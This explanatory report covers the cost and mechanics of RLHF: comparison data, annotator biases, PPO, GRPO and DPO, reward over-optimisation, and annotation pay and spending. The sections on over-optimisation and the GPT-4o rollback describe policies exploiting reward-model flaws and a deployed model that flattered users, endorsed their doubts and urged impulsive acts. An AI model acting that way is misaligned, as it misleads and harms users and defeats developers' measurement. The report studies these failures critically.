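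The proof assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. This describes reward models poorly, because they are used to generalise to new answers. The experiments are better evidence. In them, the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results with datasets of up to 300,000 comparisons. However, the labels came from another reward model, with 70 billion parameters, so the experiments leave out mistakes that human annotators share.

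These curves imply that a developer who pays the same price for every comparison still pays far more for the last point of accuracy than for the first.

### Why comparisons expire

The kind of answer that annotators compare can matter as much as the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues tested this by training two reward models on equal amounts of helpfulness data. The first used about 44,000 comparisons of answers from their earliest model. The second used about 15,000 of those comparisons, about 15,000 of answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several candidates, and about 15,000 of answers from models already trained with RLHF. They then trained a policy against each reward model with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained against the second reward model.

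A reward model learns to distinguish the answers it sees in training. If an early policy often gives off-topic answers, a reward model can predict most of the annotators' choices by scoring on-topic answers higher. Once the policy always stays on topic, this rule no longer helps rank its answers. The remaining differences are ones that few annotators have judged, so the old comparisons provide little information about which of them matter.

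Developers therefore want on-policy data, meaning labels on answers from the current model or a close predecessor. Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and, before each round of training, gathered new ones on answers from the latest version of Llama 2-Chat, because the reward model's accuracy could fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. Bai and colleagues also updated their models about once a week, for about five weeks.

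Fresh comparisons are more useful but also harder to learn from. Bai and colleagues' final reward model was right on 74% of test pairs from the earliest model, 70% of those from the filtered answers and 67% of those from the RLHF models. Better answers tend to be closer in quality, and close pairs are harder to rank. On Meta's helpfulness test, the reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs where they called one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of pairs where they called one negligibly better or were unsure.

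An old comparison keeps some of its value because it remains true and can still stop a new model from falling back into an old mistake. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its training mix and saw no harm from them. The HelpSteer3 answers came from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, yet reward models trained on those comparisons scored 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, about ten points above the previous best. Both benchmarks test how well a model picks the better answer. Reward models clearly learn a good deal from old comparisons that carries over, although doing well on a benchmark doesn't guarantee useful scores for a particular policy's unusual answers.

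Lambert acknowledges that the need for on-policy data is poorly documented, and the evidence comes mainly from developers who found repeated collection useful. Still, Bai and colleagues' equal-sized test is good evidence that a developer will gain more from new comparisons than from more of the old kind, which makes annotation a recurring cost. Demonstrations are easier to reuse because a developer can fine-tune a new pretrained model on the same set.

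### How developers buy comparisons

Lambert describes how expiry affects the purchase. A developer first needs to find a data company willing to take the work. These companies have a limited supply of annotators and tend to favour customers with large budgets or famous names. The developer and the company then agree on detailed instructions, and the developer books annotators weeks ahead for high-demand subjects such as mathematics and programming.

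The company might deliver the data in weekly batches over six weeks, under a small contract worth around half a million dollars. Both sides use the early batches for calibration. The buyer checks the labels and revises the instructions where they were unclear. It usually discards a larger share of these early batches than of later ones for poor quality. If it discards a quarter of all the comparisons it bought, each one it keeps has cost a third more than the quoted price.

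By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the data improving its model. It needs working training and evaluation software before the first batch arrives, because the annotators will be comparing that model's answers. A team that falls behind may have to keep paying for comparisons of answers from a model it no longer trusts. Delaying the contract is difficult because the company has scheduled its workforce around it. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on comparisons that never contribute to a final model.

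Stiennon and colleagues did more of this work themselves. They trained annotators on a shared set of examples, explained their own choices and kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. After that, 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a common pool, which let the researchers compare annotators and show them where they disagreed. They also repeated one type of comparison in most batches to detect changes in standards over time. The price of a label does not include the time the researchers spent on this work, although the labels depend on it.

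### Biases the reward model inherits

A reward model can learn an annotator's habits along with their judgement, and the best-measured example is a preference for length. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model gave the edited version a higher score. It did so 82.8% of the time, almost as often as a separate group of people preferred the edit. When the improvement made the summary shorter, however, the reward model scored the edited version higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. The reward model had therefore exaggerated any preference its annotators had for longer summaries. Longer summaries often cover more of a post, and length is probably easier to learn than coverage.

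Lambert lists several other biases. Annotators may favour certain formatting, give too much weight to an answer's opening words, or reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Someone who has just typed an opinion into a chat may not fairly judge an answer that contradicts it. A developer could ask a different person to judge, but the conversation can't continue until that person has chosen an answer, which makes long chats impractical.

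Instructions can create a bias too. OpenAI told InstructGPT's annotators to reward humility about uncertain matters. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model generated an answer that listed the factors involved and claimed nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging. The choice of annotation company may also affect the labels. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators usually rated one answer clearly better, while annotators from the translation company Translated rated many more pairs as near ties. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may train their workers differently, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier.

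When judging correctness, the most serious bias is towards answers that only look right. Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The researchers also tested their reward model on two answers about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admitted not knowing. The other was long and fluent but gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. The reward model gave the second answer a much higher score. People wrote both answers, though, so they may have differed from anything in the model's training data.

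A developer can correct for length fairly easily by comparing answers of similar length. A false claim that annotators consistently miss is harder to correct, because they label the answer containing it as the better one. Buying more comparisons from the same people would only reinforce the mistake in the reward model.

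## Training the policy against the learned reward

In the last stage of RLHF, the policy generates a huge number of answers and the reward model scores them. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model is trained because collecting human feedback on these answers in real time is costly.

The reward model's scores are reliable only on answers similar to those annotators have compared, so developers penalise the policy for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the SFT model.

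### The objective and its solution

The usual objective for a prompt x is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers the policy writes, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model give every answer the same probability. If the policy is 20 times as likely as the reference model to write an answer, that answer contributes log 20, or about 3, to the average each time it comes up. The coefficient β sets how much reward the penalty subtracts for each unit of divergence.

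Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the policy that maximises this objective exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. We can check the solution by writing r in terms of π* and substituting it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β D_KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and a divergence is never negative, so the best choice is π = π*.

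Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write either of two answers, with rewards of 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the formula makes the better answer e² (about 7.4) times as likely as the other, so its probability is 88%. At β = 0.1, the ratio is e¹⁰ (about 22,000), and the better answer's probability is over 99.9%.

The policy stops at 88% in the first case because of the penalty. Its average reward is 0.88 and its divergence is 0.33, so the objective comes to 0.72. Always writing the better answer would earn a reward of 1 but raise the divergence to 0.69, and the objective would fall to 0.65.

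If the reward model swapped the two answers' scores, the worse answer would get 88% at β = 0.5 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. Lowering β makes the policy depend more on the reward model, and therefore on the labels it was trained on.

### One PPO update

Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Developers instead use reinforcement learning to move the model toward it in small steps. The standard algorithm for RLHF has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced.

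In each update, the policy first writes answers to a batch of prompts. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the software subtracts the KL penalty token by token. Another network, the value model, predicts at each token how much reward the rest of the answer will bring. The advantage is the reward that followed minus this prediction.

Suppose an answer scores 1.5, its KL penalties add up to 0.3, and the value model predicted 0.8 at the start. The advantage at that point is 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.4, so training makes this way of answering more likely. If the value model had predicted 1.6, perhaps because the prompt was easy, the advantage would be −0.4 and training would make the same answer less likely.

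Generating answers takes time, so developers usually take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers, and without some limit the steps could become far too large. PPO therefore maximises a clipped objective, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) gives in this form, apart from the symbols:

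$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\right)\right]$$

A_t is the advantage at token t. The ratio ρ_t is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the version of the policy that generated the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit.

With ε = 0.2, if a token starts at a probability of 0.10 and has a positive advantage, raising its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability helps only until it reaches 0.08. The objective uses the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so training can still correct a step in the wrong direction. For example, if a token with a positive advantage has fallen to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller, and training can still push the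 probability back up.

The software also trains the value model on the answers' rewards, then discards the batch and generates new answers with the policy. Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, and the KL penalty limits its overall distance from the reference model.

### Replacing the value model with a group average

PPO needs a value model in memory alongside the policy, the reference model and the reward model. Lambert notes that researchers have no settled way of training a value model from a language model. Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model even for their 175-billion-parameter policy, partly because training a larger one could be unstable.

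Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its DeepSeekMath work, does without a value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage depends on how it compares with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If four answers score 3, 2, 2 and 1, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 0.71. The advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Clipping works as it does in PPO, but the KL penalty usually goes into the objective rather than the reward.

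GRPO needs more answers per prompt than PPO, and it learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all score the same. Dividing by the standard deviation of the scores also gives extra weight to groups in which nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. If one of eight answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the successful answer gets an advantage of 2.65. If four succeed, each gets an advantage of 1. The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, but Lambert points out that a rare success on a hard prompt may be just what the policy should learn from.

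Clipping can also lose such a success, because a token outside the permitted range stops contributing to the update, even if it begins a correct but unusual argument. Some newer algorithms address this by calculating one ratio for the whole answer or by limiting a token's weight without removing it. These changes don't affect how many comparisons a developer must buy, because the algorithms take the reward as given.

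### Training on comparisons directly

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip reinforcement learning altogether. Rearranging the solution above gives the reward for which any particular policy would be the best one:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for any two answers to one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the rest into the loss that normally trains a reward model gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

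$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_w is the answer the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. At the start, the policy matches the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted chance that the annotator prefers y_w is 50%. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, in smaller steps as the gap between the two logarithms grows.

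With β = 0.1, a prediction of 73% requires the chosen answer to become about 22,000 times as likely relative to the rejected one. Over an answer of 500 tokens, this amounts to raising each token's probability by about 2%.

DPO uses no separate reward model or value model and doesn't generate answers during training. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it better than PPO at controlling the sentiment of text and at least as good at summarising and answering single questions.

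DPO still needs the human comparisons that would have trained a reward model, and it normally starts from an SFT model, which needs demonstrations. It therefore reduces computation and engineering work but not annotation. It may even need new comparisons sooner, because basic DPO learns only from the pairs in its dataset, whereas a reward model can score the policy's newest answers, though less reliably.

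### What the procedure achieved in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose requests were not in its training data. Annotators preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73% of the time, which is the best measure of what comparisons and reinforcement learning added to training on demonstrations.

Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Customers had written most of the test prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers repeated the test on prompts written for GPT-3. They found much the same preferences, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. Annotators put helpfulness first when they labeled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness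 first in the final evaluation.

Training with PPO lowered the model's scores on the reading tests SQuAD and DROP, on French-to-English translation, and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss on other tasks an alignment tax.

Training InstructGPT with PPO lowered its scores on several public NLP benchmarks. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO updates reduced this loss without making annotators like the answers less. The HellaSwag score rose above GPT-3's, and scores on other benchmarks partly recovered. Raising β, the weight of the KL penalty, worked less well. It cut the reward significantly, and scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered.

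SFT and the PPO stage together took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. Pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, SFT took 4.9 and PPO took 60, where one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second. Ouyang and colleagues describe the combined cost of computation and data collection as a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. But they also thought it prohibitively expensive for people to supervise a model on every task it performs, and hoped that training on some tasks would carry over to others.

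### When a higher score means worse answers

Over-optimisation begins when the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its answers get worse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers, whose true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward is weighted 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The resulting rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets a slightly higher reward than the best one.

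Suppose the reference model writes the first two answers 49% of the time each and the worst one 2% of the time. With these invented starting probabilities, the formula for the best policy gives:

| Policy | Probability of the worst answer | Average reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.05 | 5% | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| β = 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

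Moderate optimisation improves the answers because it mostly moves probability from the second answer to the first. Much stronger optimisation picks out the one answer whose score is badly wrong. A test on the reference model's answers might have missed this error, since that answer comes up only one time in fifty.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models. The experiment would have needed far too many human labels, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judgement. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised against each proxy and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

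They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy stays the same, writes n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fit the gold reward R:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constant a describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it later. Both depend on the proxy and the method. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.25 when d is 2.5 and falls back to zero when d is 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

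Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to the policy leaving the range of answers on which the proxy was trained. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the proxy gives ever higher scores to answers that have become far too long. The researchers had seen optimised policies produce such answers in other experiments. Random noise in the proxy does not explain the fall. If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, about half of any apparent gain is real, and under fairly simple assumptions the true quality keeps rising.

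Two obvious remedies for over-optimisation, a larger policy and a KL penalty, had limited benefits in these experiments. The larger of two policies started out better but over-optimised about as much as the smaller one, and its gold reward peaked at nearly the same divergence. The KL penalty acted like stopping the training early, keeping the policy closer to its starting point without producing better answers at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

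Later experiments found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length did not remove the problem. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from lists of grading criteria. On a separate medical test, the policy's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

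An imperfect reward model doesn't always lead to a decline, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour answers that optimisation can reach.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model widely used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

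The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. A thumbs-down usually identifies a real fault, but users may also give a thumbs-up to an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

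OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. But such trials count thumbs-up ratings among other measures, so they could easily have the same fault as the reward. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

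OpenAI began rolling out the update on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the model's sycophancy was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

OpenAI made several changes in the same update and published no curve of reward against quality, so the case does not prove that gentler optimisation would have prevented the problem. It does show that having many labels helps little when they measure the wrong thing. Users supply huge numbers of ratings at almost no cost, yet a few experienced testers had noticed something the ratings missed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking a finished model against human judgements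 kept out of training, along with other tests. Those judgements also have to measure more than whether users are pleased.

### How far the labels allow training to go

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons used to train their proxy reward models. With fewer than about 2,000, a reward model of any size did little better than chance, and optimising against it achieved little. Beyond that, more comparisons produced better gold scores and less over-optimisation. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times instead of once made no difference.

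The theory of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the best limit on a policy's KL divergence from its starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Moving the policy another 2.3 units away would therefore require about ten times as many comparisons. A limit below the best one leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a limit above it risks over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model in their experiments, so they did not test this rule while training a policy.

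Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes also helps, with similarly diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a training run into k rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, adds b·d·log k to the final gold reward for the same total distance d. By this estimate, going from four rounds to eight adds only as much reward as going from one to two. If every round needs the same number of labels, each equal gain requires twice as many additional labels as the one before. The estimate assumes that a and b stay constant between rounds, and it must eventually fail as the rounds get shorter. Still, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes later research in which retraining on fresh human feedback slowed over-optimisation but brought smaller gains each time.

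The accuracy of the labels matters as well as their number. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of ways to test reward models, which found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted RLHF results. But in one of Aouad and colleagues' tests, the gains grew with the dataset roughly as predicted even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

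The scores from Gao and colleagues' gold model were correct by definition, and they acknowledge that their experiments leave out cases where people choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. Stronger optimisation makes the policy more likely to repeat any false claim that annotators regularly miss. A developer who wants to optimise harder therefore needs more comparisons, made by people who can spot the current policy's errors.

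## What expert annotation costs today

Annotators who can spot a strong model's errors usually have another profession, so developers have to pay them professional rates. Those rates are hard to determine because job advertisements list the most a platform might pay, annotators often earn less, and developers pay more than annotators receive.

### Pay by kind of work

Most published rates come from the companies that recruit annotators, or from sites that collect their advertisements. Dagens PS, a Swedish business news site, gives several figures from Mercor, the data supplier that tested the junior accountants. One is an average for AI trainers in general, which Mercor compiled from job sites such as Glassdoor. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) gives Mercor's own average for October 2026, and PYMNTS reports the maximum rates that Bloomberg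 found in recruiters' advertisements that month. The median in the table comes from AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, which draws on 3,262 advertised rates.

| Work | Dollars per hour | Kind of figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks | 12–25 | Usual range, 2026 | Dagens PS |
| AI trainers in general | 31 | Average, 2026 | Dagens PS |
| All listings on 49 platforms | 50 | Median advertised rate, 5 December 2026 | AITraining.jobs |
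| All work at Mercor | 110 | Average, October 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Lawyers at Mercor | 60–150 | Advertised range, 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Finance specialists at Mercor | 60–180 | Advertised range, 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Doctors at Mercor | 110–250 | Advertised range, 2026 | Dagens PS |
| Software engineers | Up to 120 | Advertised ceiling, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
| Condensed matter physicists | Up to 170 | Advertised ceiling, October 2026 | PYMNTS |
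| Civil rights attorneys | Up to 400 | Advertised ceiling, October 2026 | PYMNTS |

Mercor's average pay is three and a half times that of AI trainers overall. It was $95 in late 2025, according to *Inside the meteoric rise of Mercor*, so it rose by about 16% in a year. The rise may reflect a move towards better-paid fields rather than higher pay for any particular lawyer or doctor.

The $400 ceiling is the figure most likely to mislead. OpenTrain AI's *Civil Rights Attorney, BigLaw* (2026), an August listing with the same ceiling, offers $140 to $400 an hour, so someone who gets the job could earn little more than a third of the maximum. Applicants need an active US bar licence and substantial experience in civil rights law. The site offers the same range to criminal defence, corporate and immigration lawyers with experience at large firms, so the rate seems to have little to do with civil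 rights law itself.

Advertised pay can depend as much on the platform as on the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares median advertised rates over the four weeks to 4 December 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, Surge AI, one of the largest data suppliers, advertised a median of $300 an hour, while the smaller Volga Partners advertised $24. For medicine and nursing, Handshake AI advertised $180 and Invisible $37. Some of this gap must come from the breadth of the categories, since a nurse and a heart surgeon both count as medicine, but developers still have no standard price to look up for an hour of a doctor's time.

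Pay also varies by country. Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, advertises up to $180 an hour for doctors in the United States, $12.50 for Swahili speakers in Tanzania and $7.50 for Tagalog speakers in the Philippines. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) takes these rates from an essay by Julián Posada, a Yale researcher who has spent six years interviewing platform workers.

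### What annotators take home

Annotators earn less than their stated hourly rate if the platform pays for fewer hours than they work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a communications expert whose client drastically cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. If a platform offers $50 an hour and allows one hour for a task, someone who needs 90 minutes earns about $33 an hour, or nothing if the platform doesn't pay for late work.

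Rates can also fall between projects. Infobae reports that one designer labelled videos for Meta at $21 an hour until the project ended, and that the same work reappeared days later under another name at $16. In Finland, the public broadcaster Yle found a company promising Swedish-speaking annotators at least €26 an hour, while workers on LinkedIn described earning as little as €3.

Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims in California over unpaid wages and expenses. They deny breaking the law, and as of 17 November 2026 the judge had not ruled on final approval of the settlement. Plaintiffs in a Texas lawsuit accuse Mercor of wrongly treating lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors and of deducting hours before paying them.

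Other experts are paid well. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor who has worked through Mercor for a year, told Fast Company that it pays him as much per hour as medicine does. But few people seem to do this full time. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day, which at $111 an hour buys about 36,000 hours of work a day. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts over 30,000 Mercor contractors active in a given week, so the average one would work about eight hours a week. This is a rough estimate because the two figures may come from different months, but it suggests that a laboratory is mostly buying spare time from people with other jobs, and that more money might buy more of it.

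### From crowd work to professionals

In 2020, a Venezuelan computing teacher named Rogelio earned just over $2 on his first day labelling images. He worked on Hive and Remotasks, Scale AI's platform, where people drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones to train self-driving cars. Infobae reports that he and his 13-year-old son made $20 one day that December. The work required patience and decent eyesight, and Scale could hire for it wherever wages were lowest.

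The 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT in 2022 had to write well and follow long instructions, but they mostly didn't need professional training. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT late that year, laboratories bought far more ratings of chatbot answers. As the answers improved, only someone with medical training could tell good medical advice from bad. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) describes how Surge AI became one of the two main suppliers of such ratings, with tighter quality checks than its rivals and pay of around $30 an hour.

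In early 2024, Scale asked Mercor, then a small automated staffing agency, for 1,200 software engineers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI labs were trying to teach their models to program. When the engineers complained that Scale had missed payments, Mercor's founder, Brendan Foody, decided to sell to the labs directly. In March of that year, Scale closed Remotasks in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* reports that by 2025 most of Mercor's competitors had also concluded that the labs wanted experts.

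Experts now spend much of their time writing rather than choosing between two answers. They invent clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct the model's answers. They also write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading answers. Surge advertises that its experts include Supreme Court litigators and winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. On Prolific, a British platform for paid online studies and data work, experts make up 30% of participants.

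Professionals have joined the earlier annotation workforce without replacing it. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told The Verge that laboratories keep buying the old kinds of data along with the new, and Outlier still advertises for Tagalog speakers. So the average hourly price of annotation has probably risen much less than the hourly price of people who can handle hard questions. Foody claims that demand for Mercor's experts is three to four times what it can supply. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with his company's rising average pay.

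### What the laboratory pays for

Mercor's contractors receive between 60% and 70% of what its customers pay, according to Sacra. The rest covers Mercor's costs and profit. *Meet the world's youngest self-made billionaire* (Roytburg, 2025) describes a similar split in Mercor's first deal, in which the client paid $500 a week for a developer and the developer got about 70%. If the same split applies to the average expert, who earns $110 an hour, the laboratory pays between $157 and $183 an hour. If a lawyer does earn $400 an hour, the laboratory would pay between $570 and $670.

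Lambert describes a small six-week order for comparisons at about $500,000. He doesn't say how that sum divides between annotator pay and fees, but if 65% went to annotators, it would buy roughly 2,950 hours from experts who earn $110 an hour. That is about 25 people working 20 hours a week for the six weeks. The same money would buy about 10,500 hours from general annotators at $31 an hour.

Contract terms also affect the price. Suppliers often discount the first batches to win a customer, so later batches may cost a laboratory more than its early orders suggest. Standard terms often forbid buyers from openly releasing what they make with the data. This makes it hard for several developers to share the cost of one dataset, and the same expert may end up answering similar questions for each of them. Lambert adds that some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after the customer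 threatened legal or financial action.

### How much laboratories spend altogether

Nobody outside the laboratories has good statistics on total spending. *Feeding the machine* gives a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders of over $10 billion for 2025, the vast majority of it from about five companies. In *A Stargate for Data* (2026), Will DePue puts spending across vendors at roughly $7 billion a year as of July 2026. He excludes laboratories' in-house work and doesn't explain how he reached the figure. Lu (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, cites TIME magazine's figure of about $1 billion a year for each leading laboratory, which would come to $5 billion for five of them.

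The estimate for mid-2026 is oddly lower than the one for 2025, even though the suppliers whose accounts have leaked were growing very fast. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% of it came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Information also reports that Handshake's revenue from AI training was running at nearly $1 billion a year, up from $550 million in January. Laboratories' in-house work might explain part of the difference between the two market estimates, but more likely at least one of them is quite inaccurate.

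The suppliers' revenues offer a partial check on these estimates. Scale expected about $2 billion for 2025, some of it from software applications and government contracts. Mercor's revenue for that year was about $360 million, judging by its figures. Surge reportedly made more than $1 billion in 2024. Together these come to roughly $3.4 billion. The total could exceed $10 billion only if Surge grew several times over in a single year, or if smaller suppliers and the laboratories' own teams accounted for most of the remainder. Either is possible, but the lower estimates fit the suppliers' reported revenues better.

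Adding up suppliers' announcements would overstate the total. Companies often quote annualised revenue, which scales a recent month or quarter up to a full year. Mercor announced annualised revenue of $500 million in September 2025, well above what it took in that calendar year. The sum would also count some money twice. When Scale bought engineers' time from Mercor and sold the resulting data to a laboratory, both companies counted the money as revenue.

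DePue expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030. To get there from $7 billion, spending would have to almost double every year for four years. In the same essay, he calls a tenfold rise by 2030, to about $70 billion, quite reasonable. He argues that models improve when developers increase data and computation together, that useful public text is running out, and that the remaining useful data is held inside companies or in people's heads. His forecast includes licences for private datasets and projects like Anthropic's scanning of books, as well as annotation.

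### Human data against computation

The best-known claim about the relative cost of human work comes from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. They compared the estimated 2024 revenues of major labelling companies, including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, with the reported compute costs of training six leading models released that year, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The companies' total revenue was about 3.1 times the total compute cost.

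The two totals cover different things. The labelling total counts everything the suppliers sold in a year, including data for models that were never released, data that buyers threw away, and Scale's work for customers outside AI laboratories. It leaves out annotators whom laboratories employed directly. The computing total covers only each model's final training run, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in their notes, and excludes earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres.

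Those experiments cost far more than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, written for Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to final training runs for released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

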